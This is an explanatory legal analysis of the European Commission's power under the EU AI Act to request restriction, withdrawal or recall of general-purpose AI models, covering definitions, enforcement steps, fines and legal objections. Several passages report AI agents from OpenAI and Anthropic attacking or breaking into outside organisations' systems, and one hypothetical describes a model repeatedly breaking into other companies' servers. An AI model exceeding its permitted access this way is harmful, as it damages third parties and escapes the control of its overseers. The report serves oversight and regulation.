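# EU AI Act powers to restrict, withdraw or recall general-purpose AI models with systemic risk

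## The models, the market and the enforcers

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. As an EU regulation, it binds companies directly in all 27 member states, and its duties have begun in stages since it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its provisions cover products that use AI, such as software that sorts job applications. A shorter part covers the large models on which many of those products run, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces that part itself. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request that the company behind such a model "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model", according to the European Commission's *Article 93*.

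Proposals in the United States pursue a similar aim in different ways. Some would require the developer to stop, and others would require a halt at the data centre or cluster of AI chips where developers train and run models. The EU power applies to the supply of a model in the EU, and its reach depends on what the Act counts as a model, as supply and as a withdrawal.

### Models and systems

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works out, from the input it receives, how to produce outputs such as text, predictions or decisions. In practice, users operate the system, and a model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system.

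OpenAI supplies both general-purpose models and AI systems. Its GPT-5 is a general-purpose model. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, lists it alongside Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3. ChatGPT is an AI system, which combines a model that writes the answers with a chat window, user accounts and safety filters. OpenAI also sells access to its models through an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send requests and receive answers. A firm that uses the API to build a legal research tool becomes the provider of a new AI system, and the Act calls it a downstream provider. OpenAI remains the provider of the model.

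A measure against a model reaches further than one against a product built on it. If an authority took ChatGPT off the market, other companies could still use GPT-5 in their own products. If OpenAI withdrew GPT-5 at the Commission's request, ChatGPT and every other product in the EU that depends on the model would lose it. A company also cannot avoid the model rules by selling only a finished product. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for model providers treats integrating a model into an application as one way of placing that model on the market.

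Those guidelines also give a rough test, under which a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the unit developers use to measure training computation) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The test can misclassify models on either side of that threshold. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

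None of this was in the Commission's original proposal of April 2021, which sorted AI by use. It banned a few uses, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as recruitment and credit scoring, and left most others alone. A model with no fixed use had no obvious place in that scheme. The member states added provisions on general-purpose AI to their negotiating position in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and in June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for makers of what it called foundation models. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules late in the negotiations, preferring codes of conduct. The December 2023 compromise put light duties on all providers of general-purpose models and heavier ones on the providers of the most capable models.

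### How a model comes to carry systemic risk

The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Article 3 ties this term to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or its effects on areas such as public health, security or fundamental rights, and must be able to spread at scale. Examples in the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) include lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons, problems in controlling autonomous models, and large-scale disinformation.

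Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model can be classed as having systemic risk in two ways. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, as measured by technical tools and benchmarks. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total, a hundred times the figure in the rough test for a general-purpose model. The second is for the European Commission to designate the model as having equivalent capabilities or impact, which it can do even if training took far less than 10^25 FLOP.

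The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to begin the procedure by notifying the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the first condition or after "it becomes known that it will be met". A company that plans a training run above the threshold may therefore have to notify before the run ends, and the Commission may learn of a model long before anyone in the EU can use it.

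When it notifies the Commission, a provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite the computation used to train it. The extra duties for models with systemic risk still apply while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission interprets the Act to mean that these duties start when the model crosses the computation threshold and continue if it rejects the argument, but end when the provider is told of the decision if it accepts.

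The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. Annex XIII to the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's number of parameters, benchmark results and user base. A model is presumed to have a high market impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission may also designate a model that its provider failed to notify. A provider that wants the Commission to reconsider a designation must wait six months and give new reasons. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

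The threshold is a fixed number, but the definition it supports changes with the state of the art. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pressed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can make the change alone by a delegated act, which is secondary legislation it adopts under powers in the main law. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had made no commitment by April 2026, although observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review, and the consolidated text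 of 27 July 2026 still sets it at 10^25. A higher threshold would remove some models from the presumption of systemic risk, but the Commission could still designate them individually.

### What providers must do

Every provider of a general-purpose model has the duties in the European Commission's *Article 53*, and a provider from outside the EU has one more under Article 54:

- keep technical documentation on the model, including its training, testing and evaluation, and hand it to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises models) or to national authorities on request;
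- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training;
- cooperate with the Commission and national authorities;
- if established outside the EU, appoint a representative in the EU before placing the model on the market.

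For models with systemic risk, the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a reference copy of the law on a non-profit's website, has four additional duties:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from its development, its release or its use;
- track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay;
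- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters public are exempt from the two documentation duties and, under certain conditions, from the duty to appoint a representative. These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk.

Providers may show compliance by following a code of practice. The Commission published one for general-purpose models on 10 July 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A provider that does not follow the code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. These articles do not require a provider to get the Commission's permission before releasing a model, so the Commission's strongest measures come after release.

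### Supply as the regulated event

That sequence comes from EU product law. The manufacturer of a toy or a medical device must make sure the product meets the legal requirements before selling it. National market surveillance authorities check goods once they are on sale and can order unsafe ones off the shelves. The AI Act uses the same system, including the CE mark and the market surveillance authorities. It also overlaps with the older laws. A legal update in Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that the Act's high-risk rules apply directly to AI safety components in toys, radio equipment and medical devices.

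Article 2 of the AI Act, as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, notes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market, and that Article 3 excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release from the definition of a general-purpose model. Much of the argument over training and internal use depends on how far that exclusion goes.

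Article 3 defines "making available on the market" as any supply of an AI system or model "for distribution or use" in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. "Placing on the market" is the first such supply. The Commission's guidelines count access through an API, a download or a cloud service, so a free chatbot or download can qualify if it is supplied as part of a commercial activity.

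Withdrawal covers any step "aiming to prevent" an AI system that is still "in the supply chain" from reaching the market. Recall applies to an AI system that deployers already have, and covers any step aimed at its return to the provider or at "taking out of service or disabling the use" of it. The Act's definition of "deployer" excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Read literally, the definition of recall therefore covers business and public-sector users but not a private person who chats with a bot at home.

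The definitions of "withdrawal" and "recall" in Article 3 mention AI systems but not models. They date from the 2021 proposal, which had no rules on models, and the legislators did not adapt them when they gave the Commission a power to have models withdrawn or recalled. Article 3 does not define "restrict" at all. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, which marks each change to the original text, shows that the amendments of July 2026 left the gap open.

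The natural approach is to apply the same two meanings to models, so that withdrawal stops further supply and recall deals with access that customers already have. The two measures have similar effects for a model available only through an API, because the provider runs the model on machines it controls and can cut off both new and existing customers. The difference is much greater for a model whose weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) anyone may download. The provider can remove the files from its own site, but it has no ready means of disabling the copies on other people's computers.

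### Who enforces what

The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through the AI Office. Article 3 defines the Office as a function of the Commission and treats references to the Office as references to the Commission, so the Office is not a separate agency.

National authorities normally enforce the rules for AI systems. Each member state must designate a market surveillance authority, which can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. Many governments have been slow to do so. The deadline was 2 August 2025, but in March 2026 Marcelin counted only eight of the 27 member states on the Commission's list of national contact points.

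The Commission now largely supervises companies that supply both an AI model and a system built on it. This follows from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office now oversees AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model. It also oversees systems inside the very large online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. In the earlier example, the AI Office supervises GPT-5 and ChatGPT, while a national authority supervises the other firm's legal research tool. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog,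 covers AI systems that EU institutions use.

The AI Office also relies on outside information. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure tool for whistleblowers who work with AI providers, and a separate channel for downstream providers to report suspected infringements by the company whose model they use. The 60-member scientific panel supports both the Office and the national authorities.

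### The timetable

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties apply to providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties, including by fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Providers must have brought models already on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance |

For a year, model providers had duties that nobody could enforce. The AI Office spent that time on guidance and on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. It has described such dialogues as its preferred first tool even now that it has formal powers. It also promised that during the first year it would presume good faith in companies that had signed the code of practice but had not yet carried out all of its commitments. The Digital Omnibus postponed the main requirements for high-risk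 AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not change the dates for models.

A model's compliance deadline depends on when it was first supplied in the EU. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the cut-off, so it had to meet the new obligations from the start. Its older GPT-4, on sale since March 2023, has until August 2027 to comply. Between August 2026 and August 2027, the Commission can therefore demand full compliance for a company's newer model while the company still has time to bring an older one into line.

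## The case that the Commission can already take a model off the market

On 11 September 2026, a journalist at the European Commission's daily briefing asked about incidents in which OpenAI's AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision, had attacked or misused outside websites. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier answered that the AI Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". He said the Commission could evaluate models, demand that providers reduce risks and, in extreme cases, "also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), who took the quotations from the news agency AFP, wrote in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that it was new for the Commission to publicly raise a recall in connection with particular incidents.

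Regnier did not set out the legal reasoning, but most of it is in the Act. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, without first going to a court or winning a vote of the member states. Article 101 allows it to fine a provider that does not comply. The word "request" leaves some doubt about whether the provider must comply, but the possible fine is a strong reason to do so.

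The Act makes few of the steps before withdrawal or recall compulsory, and much of the strength of the Commission's position comes from being able to skip the rest. Lawyers tend to present the powers as a series of escalating steps. Wilson Sonsini (2026), for example, starts with information requests and ends with withdrawal or recall "in serious cases".

### How a case starts

Article 89 allows the AI Office to monitor providers' compliance with the Act, including whether they follow approved codes of practice. Recital 162, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, adds that the Office may investigate on its own initiative or when a national market surveillance authority asks it to.

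Companies that build on someone else's model have a right to complain. Under Article 89 (ai-act-law.eu), a complaint must give the model provider's point of contact, describe the facts and identify the provisions the provider has allegedly broken. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts complaints in any official EU language, but not anonymous ones, and covers only models that the provider has placed on the EU market.

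Complaints through this channel can concern any duty in Articles 53 to 55. A firm that sells a legal research tool built on GPT-5 could complain that OpenAI had withheld documentation the firm needed. It could also complain that OpenAI had failed to assess a systemic risk or report a serious incident, even if that failure had not harmed the firm's product.

Article 90 of the Act lets the scientific panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. The first ground applies to any general-purpose model, so the panel can send an alert about a model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

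An alert must give reasons, describe the facts and identify the provider's point of contact. At least a simple majority of the panel's members must approve it, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), which reproduces the panel's rules. The panel has 60 members, so an alert needs at least 31 votes, which could take time to collect during a fast-moving incident.

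After receiving an alert, the Commission informs the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, and may then use any of its powers over model providers to assess the matter, or do nothing. The Commission can also act without an alert, so the panel cannot hold up a case by not issuing one. An alert would still help the Commission in any later dispute, because a majority of the panel's independent experts would already have given their reasons in writing.

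### Requests for information

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request the documentation that providers must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they send. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work.

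A request for "any additional information" can be burdensome. Orrick's *The EU AI Act*, a law firm's overview written before enforcement began, compares the phrase with its use in competition law, where a request can cover hundreds of thousands of documents. In competition cases, the Commission asks for drafts as well as final versions because it believes drafts can reveal a company's true intentions.

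Orrick also notes that the Commission has no direct power to interview model providers' staff or inspect their premises, though it has both powers under the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. It gains inspection powers only when it acts as the market surveillance authority for an AI system, as it does for a product like ChatGPT whose provider also made the model. The Commission therefore relies heavily on the information providers send and on its own tests of their models.

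Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, said in November 2026 that the Commission always starts with requests for information but can also open investigations (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The AI Office had sent its first formal requests to model providers in August.

A formal request can come with or without informal contact beforehand. According to Cornelißen, the August requests went mainly to firms that were not yet in informal exchange with the AI Office. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. That fits the European Commission's published answers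 to providers, which reserve formal powers for cases where technical dialogue is not sufficient. This is a policy on how to use the powers, so the Commission could depart from it in a serious case without breaching Article 91.

### Testing the model

The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 92 allows this on two grounds, and in both cases the AI Office must first consult the AI Board.

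The AI Office can evaluate a model on two grounds. The first is to check whether the provider complies with the Act, which the Office can do only after it has gathered information under Article 91 and found it insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after a qualified alert. This ground covers only models with systemic risk, but the Office does not have to request information first or suspect that the provider has broken any rule.

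For the most capable models, the Commission can go straight to testing. On either ground, the Office must consult the Board but does not need its agreement.

Before its enforcement powers began in August 2026, the Commission had trouble getting access to models. That spring, it met Anthropic four or five times about Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, but did not get access, though OpenAI volunteered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* concluded that EU regulators depended on companies' goodwill. An EU spokesperson told Brussels Signal (2026) that once the powers began, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, model access".

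According to Cornelißen, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both. The timing fits the spokesperson's promise, but it does not show that ENISA got access because of the new powers.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out the detailed procedural rules on access. A decision requesting access must specify the technical means, the components of the model, the conditions and the time limit. It may also set minimum technical requirements, such as response speed and the volume of requests the connection must handle, which would prevent a provider from complying with a connection too slow for thorough testing.

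The access may include the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, up to every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to turn off logging that would record what the testers do. The regulation's stated reason is to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that could read the test questions might, for example, train the model to pass the test.

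Under the regulation, the Commission must also consider whether an outside expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has had contracts with the provider concerned or any other over at least the previous 12 months. It can recruit experts through an open call or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. The provider may submit reasoned objections to an expert, but the Commission decides whether to end the appointment.

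### Dialogue and binding commitments

The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with a provider before it requests information, access to a model, or a measure such as a withdrawal. The Act uses the word "may" each time, so a provider cannot insist on a dialogue or treat the lack of one as a breach of Article 93.

The third dialogue can end in a settlement. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk at EU level, the Commission may make them binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. For example, if a model had repeatedly broken into other companies' servers when customers gave it internet access, its provider might offer to keep that access switched off for EU customers until outside testers had examined new safeguards.

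The provider and the Commission both have reasons to prefer a negotiated outcome. The provider helps choose the measure and avoids a contested finding, and the Commission gets a result sooner than it would through litigation. The possibility of a withdrawal makes the provider more likely to offer a commitment, so the power can affect its conduct even if the Commission never uses it.

The implementing regulation allows the Commission to reopen closed proceedings when a provider breaks its binding commitments or when a measure proves ineffective. It may also do so when its decision to close relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or when the systemic risk from the model has changed significantly. The last ground matters because a model that posed an acceptable risk when the Commission closed the case might pose a greater one a year later, after its provider had connected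 it to new tools.

### The three kinds of measure

Article 93(1) allows the Commission to request measures "where necessary and appropriate". The three kinds differ in what the Commission must show before it can use them:

| Measure | Models covered | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | Any general-purpose model | None in the text, but the measure must serve one of those duties |
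| Measures to mitigate a risk | Models that raise a systemic risk at EU level | An evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Any general-purpose model | None |

The first measure suits failures such as a missing summary of training content or a provider outside the EU that has not appointed a representative. It does not mention Article 55, which sets the extra duties for models with systemic risk. If a provider neglects those duties, the Commission must use a mitigation measure, a restriction or withdrawal, or a fine.

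The best textual argument for a broad power is that the legislators required an evaluation before mitigation measures but set no such requirement in the next line, which covers restriction, withdrawal and recall. On an ordinary reading, the Commission can therefore request a withdrawal without having tested the model, and could rely instead on incident reports, the provider's own documents or a qualified alert.

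A practical argument also supports this reading. If a withdrawal always required a completed evaluation, a provider could block it by refusing access to the model. The Commission could fine the provider, but the model would stay on the market in the meantime, so a power meant for extreme cases would fail against the least cooperative companies.

One objection to this reading is that it would be strange for the Commission to need a full evaluation to ask for a better safety filter but none to remove the model altogether. However, Article 93(1) requires any measure to be "necessary and appropriate", and that test becomes harder to meet as the measure becomes more severe. To justify a withdrawal, the Commission would have to explain why a filter, a restriction or a binding commitment would not be enough.

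In most cases, the Commission would need evidence close to what an evaluation provides. Regnier's "extreme cases" and Wilson Sonsini's "serious cases" both reflect this. But the Act lets the Commission choose what evidence to rely on. Reports of a model causing harm across several countries might be enough if there was no time for testing or the provider had obstructed it.

### Restrictions short of withdrawal

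A restriction would be the easiest measure for the Commission to justify, because it can be much narrower than a ban. The Act does not define "restriction", so one could limit what the provider supplies in the EU, to whom, or in what form.

The provider could remove one function. A model that can operate other software, run code and browse the internet poses different risks from one that only answers questions. If the concern was that the model attacked outside systems, the Commission could ask the provider to disable those tools for customers in the EU and leave the rest of the service running. The legal research tool in the earlier example might lose its automatic web searches but could still summarise documents.

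The provider could also limit access to vetted users. The Decoder reported that Anthropic chose to release Claude Mythos Preview only to selected technology partners and cybersecurity companies, under a programme called Project Glasswing. This shows that a large provider can run such a scheme, at least for a model it hosts itself. A similar restriction in the EU might reserve a model's hacking abilities for security firms whose identity the provider had checked.

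Cornelißen suggests a third form, in which particular versions of a model would be unavailable in the EU market. A provider might have to keep offering an older version while it corrected the new one. The Commission could also ask a provider that planned to publish a model's weights to offer it only through an API, so that the provider could still change or switch off the model later.

Most of these steps could equally count as mitigation measures, which require an evaluation that has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Restrictions do not, so if the Commission ordered a provider to disable a function as a restriction, the provider could argue that the Commission had chosen that label to avoid the evaluation. The Commission's best reply would be that a restriction governs supply in the EU, while a mitigation measure may require changes to the model itself, such as retraining it to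 refuse certain requests.

Cornelißen describes a recall as unlikely but no longer unthinkable, and advises software teams that depend on one model version to make sure they can switch to another by changing a setting. Even a narrow restriction would affect businesses that have no part in the dispute, which would support a provider's argument that the measure goes too far.

### The provider's right to respond

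Article 94 gives the provider procedural rights before the Commission takes a measure. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, *Article 94*, these are the rights that companies already have when a national authority acts against an unsafe product, adapted as necessary for model providers.

Those rights come from *Article 18 Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), part of the EU's general regulation on market surveillance. The authority must state the exact grounds for its measure, communicate it without delay, and tell the company what remedies are available and the time limits for using them. Before acting, it must also give the company at least 10 working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent.

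In an ordinary case, the Commission could request a withdrawal as little as two weeks after telling the provider that it intends to do so. In an urgent case, the provider might have no chance to respond beforehand. The Commission also has a separate power to order interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market before an investigation is complete.

The implementing regulation gives providers more detailed protections, but mainly when they face a fine. The Commission adopted it under the provisions on evaluations and fines, and it contains no separate procedure for Article 93 measures. It expressly allows the Commission to use its other powers before opening proceedings for a fine. The Commission could therefore request a withdrawal faster than it could fine a provider for ignoring the request.

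### Fines for refusing

The fines give the earlier steps their force. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently does any of the following:

- infringes the relevant provisions of the Act;
- fails to answer a request for documents or information, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- fails to comply with a measure that the Commission has requested under Article 93;
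- fails to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, which is 15% of its turnover, and one with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

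Only the first item requires the Commission to prove that the provider broke one of the Act's substantive rules. The other three concern a failure to cooperate. A company that openly refused to withdraw a model could hardly claim that it had acted neither intentionally nor negligently, so the dispute would be about whether the request itself was lawful.

When setting the amount of a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, as well as proportionality. It must also take account of commitments the provider made in a structured dialogue or a code of practice, though Article 101 sets no fixed reduction for these commitments.

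Before fining a provider, the Commission opens proceedings, investigates and sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to submit written observations of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes. It can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline, but the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late.

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings by decision. If a downstream provider's complaint started the case, the Commission must first let that provider give its views. For example, a legal research firm that had complained about OpenAI could object before the Commission dropped the case.

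The provider can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It gets every document the findings mention, with other parties' business secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the whole file unredacted, on terms that forbid them to share the contents with the provider.

These advisers must work outside the company, and the Commission must know their names in advance. They have one week to ask for any other document to be made available in a version that the provider itself may read. Internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board and the scientific panel are not accessible, so a provider could not use the file to learn how the panel had debated an alert against it.

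The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct ends. Each request for information, request for access, invitation to a structured dialogue or opening of proceedings restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten years. Time spent in court does not count towards the limit. A provider therefore gains little by prolonging a dialogue to wait out the deadline.

### Review by the Court of Justice

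Article 101 gives the Court of Justice of the European Union "unlimited jurisdiction" over the fines. The Court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so a provider that appeals risks a larger one.

A provider that objects to the withdrawal itself, and not only to a later fine, would have to ask the EU courts to annul the request. The courts would hear the case only if they accepted that the request had binding legal effects. The Commission has a strong argument that it does, because the Act punishes non-compliance. A court that refused to review the request because it was not binding would find it hard to uphold a fine for not complying with it.

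Under the EU treaties, challenging a measure in court does not suspend it. The provider would have to ask the court for a suspension and show that waiting for a judgment would cause it serious and irreparable harm. Without a suspension, it would have to take the model off the EU market while the case continued, or keep selling it and risk a fine for refusing to comply as well.

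## The case that the EU power is weaker than it sounds

A provider could use the wording of the AI Act to resist a withdrawal. Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures, whereas other articles let authorities order them, and it uses terms that the Act defines only for AI systems. A provider that refuses risks a fine, but the Act has no working rule for imposing daily penalties until the provider complies. The Commission's emergency power to keep a model off the market appears only in secondary legislation.

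Two of these doubts appeared in responses to the Commission's consultation in spring 2026. CCIA Europe (2026), which represents computer, communications and internet companies, argued that the Commission had no authority to create the emergency power. Uuk (2026), who heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute and wants stronger enforcement, pointed out the missing rules on daily penalties in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*. The other doubts are interpretations of the text that a provider's lawyers could argue in the EU courts.

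### A request instead of an order

Article 93 is headed "Power to request measures", and it uses "request" for compliance measures, mitigation measures and withdrawals alike. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on legal powers to halt AI agents, compares it with Article 79, which has firmer wording for AI systems. Under Article 79, a national authority must itself "prohibit or restrict" a system's supply if the company responsible has not corrected a problem in time.

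The contrast became sharper in July 2026, when the Digital Omnibus added rules for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as ChatGPT. The new Article 75a, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, lets the Office ask for information "by simple request or by decision". A company does not have to answer a simple request, and the Office must tell it so. Article 75c requires the Office, where relevant, to "order" a company that has broken the rules to comply. A provider could argue that the legislators knew the difference between a request and an order, and left Article 93 as a request.

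The best reply is that a company can be fined for ignoring a measure requested under Article 93. The Office cannot fine a company for ignoring a simple request under Article 75a, only for giving a wrong or misleading answer. The two kinds of request therefore cannot have the same force.

The Commission has also treated the verb "request" as binding elsewhere. Article 92 lets it "request" access to a model for testing, and its implementing regulation calls the document that does this a "decision requesting access". The regulation has no matching provision for Article 93, but the Commission could also request a withdrawal by decision.

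Commentators describe the Article 93 measures differently. Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, uses "require" for all of them in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). Wilson Sonsini uses "require" for mitigation measures but "request" for a withdrawal, a distinction that Article 93 does not make. Christoph's reading fits the text better, because the same fine applies to every measure.

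The word "request" still matters in practice, because only the provider can carry out the measure. A national authority can itself prohibit an AI system, but a request under Article 93 changes nothing on the market until the provider responds to it. The Commission also cannot use Article 93 against anyone else in the supply chain. BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, noted that providers routinely supply models through other companies' cloud platforms and model repositories. If OpenAI refused to withdraw GPT-5, the Commission could fine OpenAI, but Article 93 would not let it instruct a cloud company to stop reselling access to the model.

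### The missing systemic-risk duties

The provision on compliance measures in Article 93 does not mention Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. The omission stands out because Article 91, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, names Article 55 in the power to request documents.

The gap matters even if critics are wrong about the legislators' motives. If the Commission learns that a provider stores the weights of a powerful model on poorly protected servers, it can demand documents about the servers and fine the provider for breaching Article 55. But it must evaluate the model before it can request better security as a mitigation measure.

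An evaluation suits that case reasonably well, because the Commission can ask for access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. It is much less suited to a failure to report incidents, because testing a model's capabilities reveals little about whether the company's staff reported an attack.

The legislators may have left out Article 55 by accident, or they may have wanted the Commission to test a model before telling its provider how to manage a systemic risk. The second explanation would help a provider argue that the Commission had relabelled a safety change as a restriction.

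The best reply is that the Commission can still enforce Article 55 through fines and binding commitments. Christoph describes Article 93 as a power to make a provider "comply with its obligations", without mentioning that its line on compliance measures omits Article 55. This description fairly summarizes the likely result in most cases, but it overstates what that line allows.

### Withdrawal without a stated reason

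The only condition for a withdrawal is that it be "necessary and appropriate". This gives the Commission room to act, but leaves open what the withdrawal must be necessary for. In Christoph's summary of the article, the AI Office acts when it "identifies noncompliance or serious systemic risk". Both are sensible reasons for a withdrawal, but neither appears in the line on withdrawals.

The difficult case is a model that complies with the Act but still causes serious harm. Article 82 lets national authorities demand action against a high-risk AI system that meets every requirement but presents a risk. The Act has no equivalent article for models, so a provider could argue that the Commission has no ground for a withdrawal unless the Act has been breached. The provider could add that the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business, and that any limit on a Charter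 right must have a basis in law and be proportionate.

The Commission could answer that Article 93 as a whole does not require a breach, because duties appear only in the line on compliance measures, while the line on mitigation measures depends on risk. This answer is convincing for a model with systemic risk, since the Act tasks the Commission with supervising that risk. It is less convincing for an ordinary general-purpose model, whose provider has duties on documentation, copyright and cooperation but none on safety. If such a model proved dangerous, the Commission would have a stronger case for acting after designating it as having systemic risk.

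### Terms written for AI systems

The Act does not equally support the three terms in Article 93 (restrict, withdraw and recall), because Article 3 defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems.

Of the three measures, restriction has the most support in the Act's definitions. Article 3 defines "making available on the market" for models as well as systems, as the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of Article 93 shows. The Commission can therefore ask a provider to limit an activity that the Act defines.

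It is less clear that a restriction can end supply altogether. Articles 79 and 83, which *The Law of Stop* reproduces, allow national authorities to "prohibit" or "restrict" an AI system. Article 93 includes "restrict" but not "prohibit". A provider could argue that a restriction must leave some supply in place, and that the Commission must request a withdrawal to end it entirely.

That would matter most for a model announced but not yet released in the EU. The definition of withdrawal covers products already "in the supply chain", and an unreleased model may not be there yet. The Commission could reply that denying every EU customer access to the model is the fullest form of restriction. This is plausible, but the legislators used "prohibit" elsewhere when they meant a complete ban.

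Recall raises a different problem, because its definition covers AI systems that deployers already have. The firm with the legal research tool is a downstream provider, and OpenAI gives it access to a model. On a literal reading, the definition excludes the customers whom a recall of GPT-5 would affect most.

A court would probably reject that reading, because the legislators applied the word "recall" to "the model" and the EU courts prefer an interpretation that gives a provision some practical effect.

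For models with public weights, the objection is as much about whether the power would work in practice as about its wording. BSA observed that a model under an open licence may be running in thousands of places across the EU, none of them hosted by its original provider. BSA was discussing the Commission's access to infrastructure, but the same fact limits a recall. CCIA Europe warned that emergency measures could be "technically unworkable" for open-source models.

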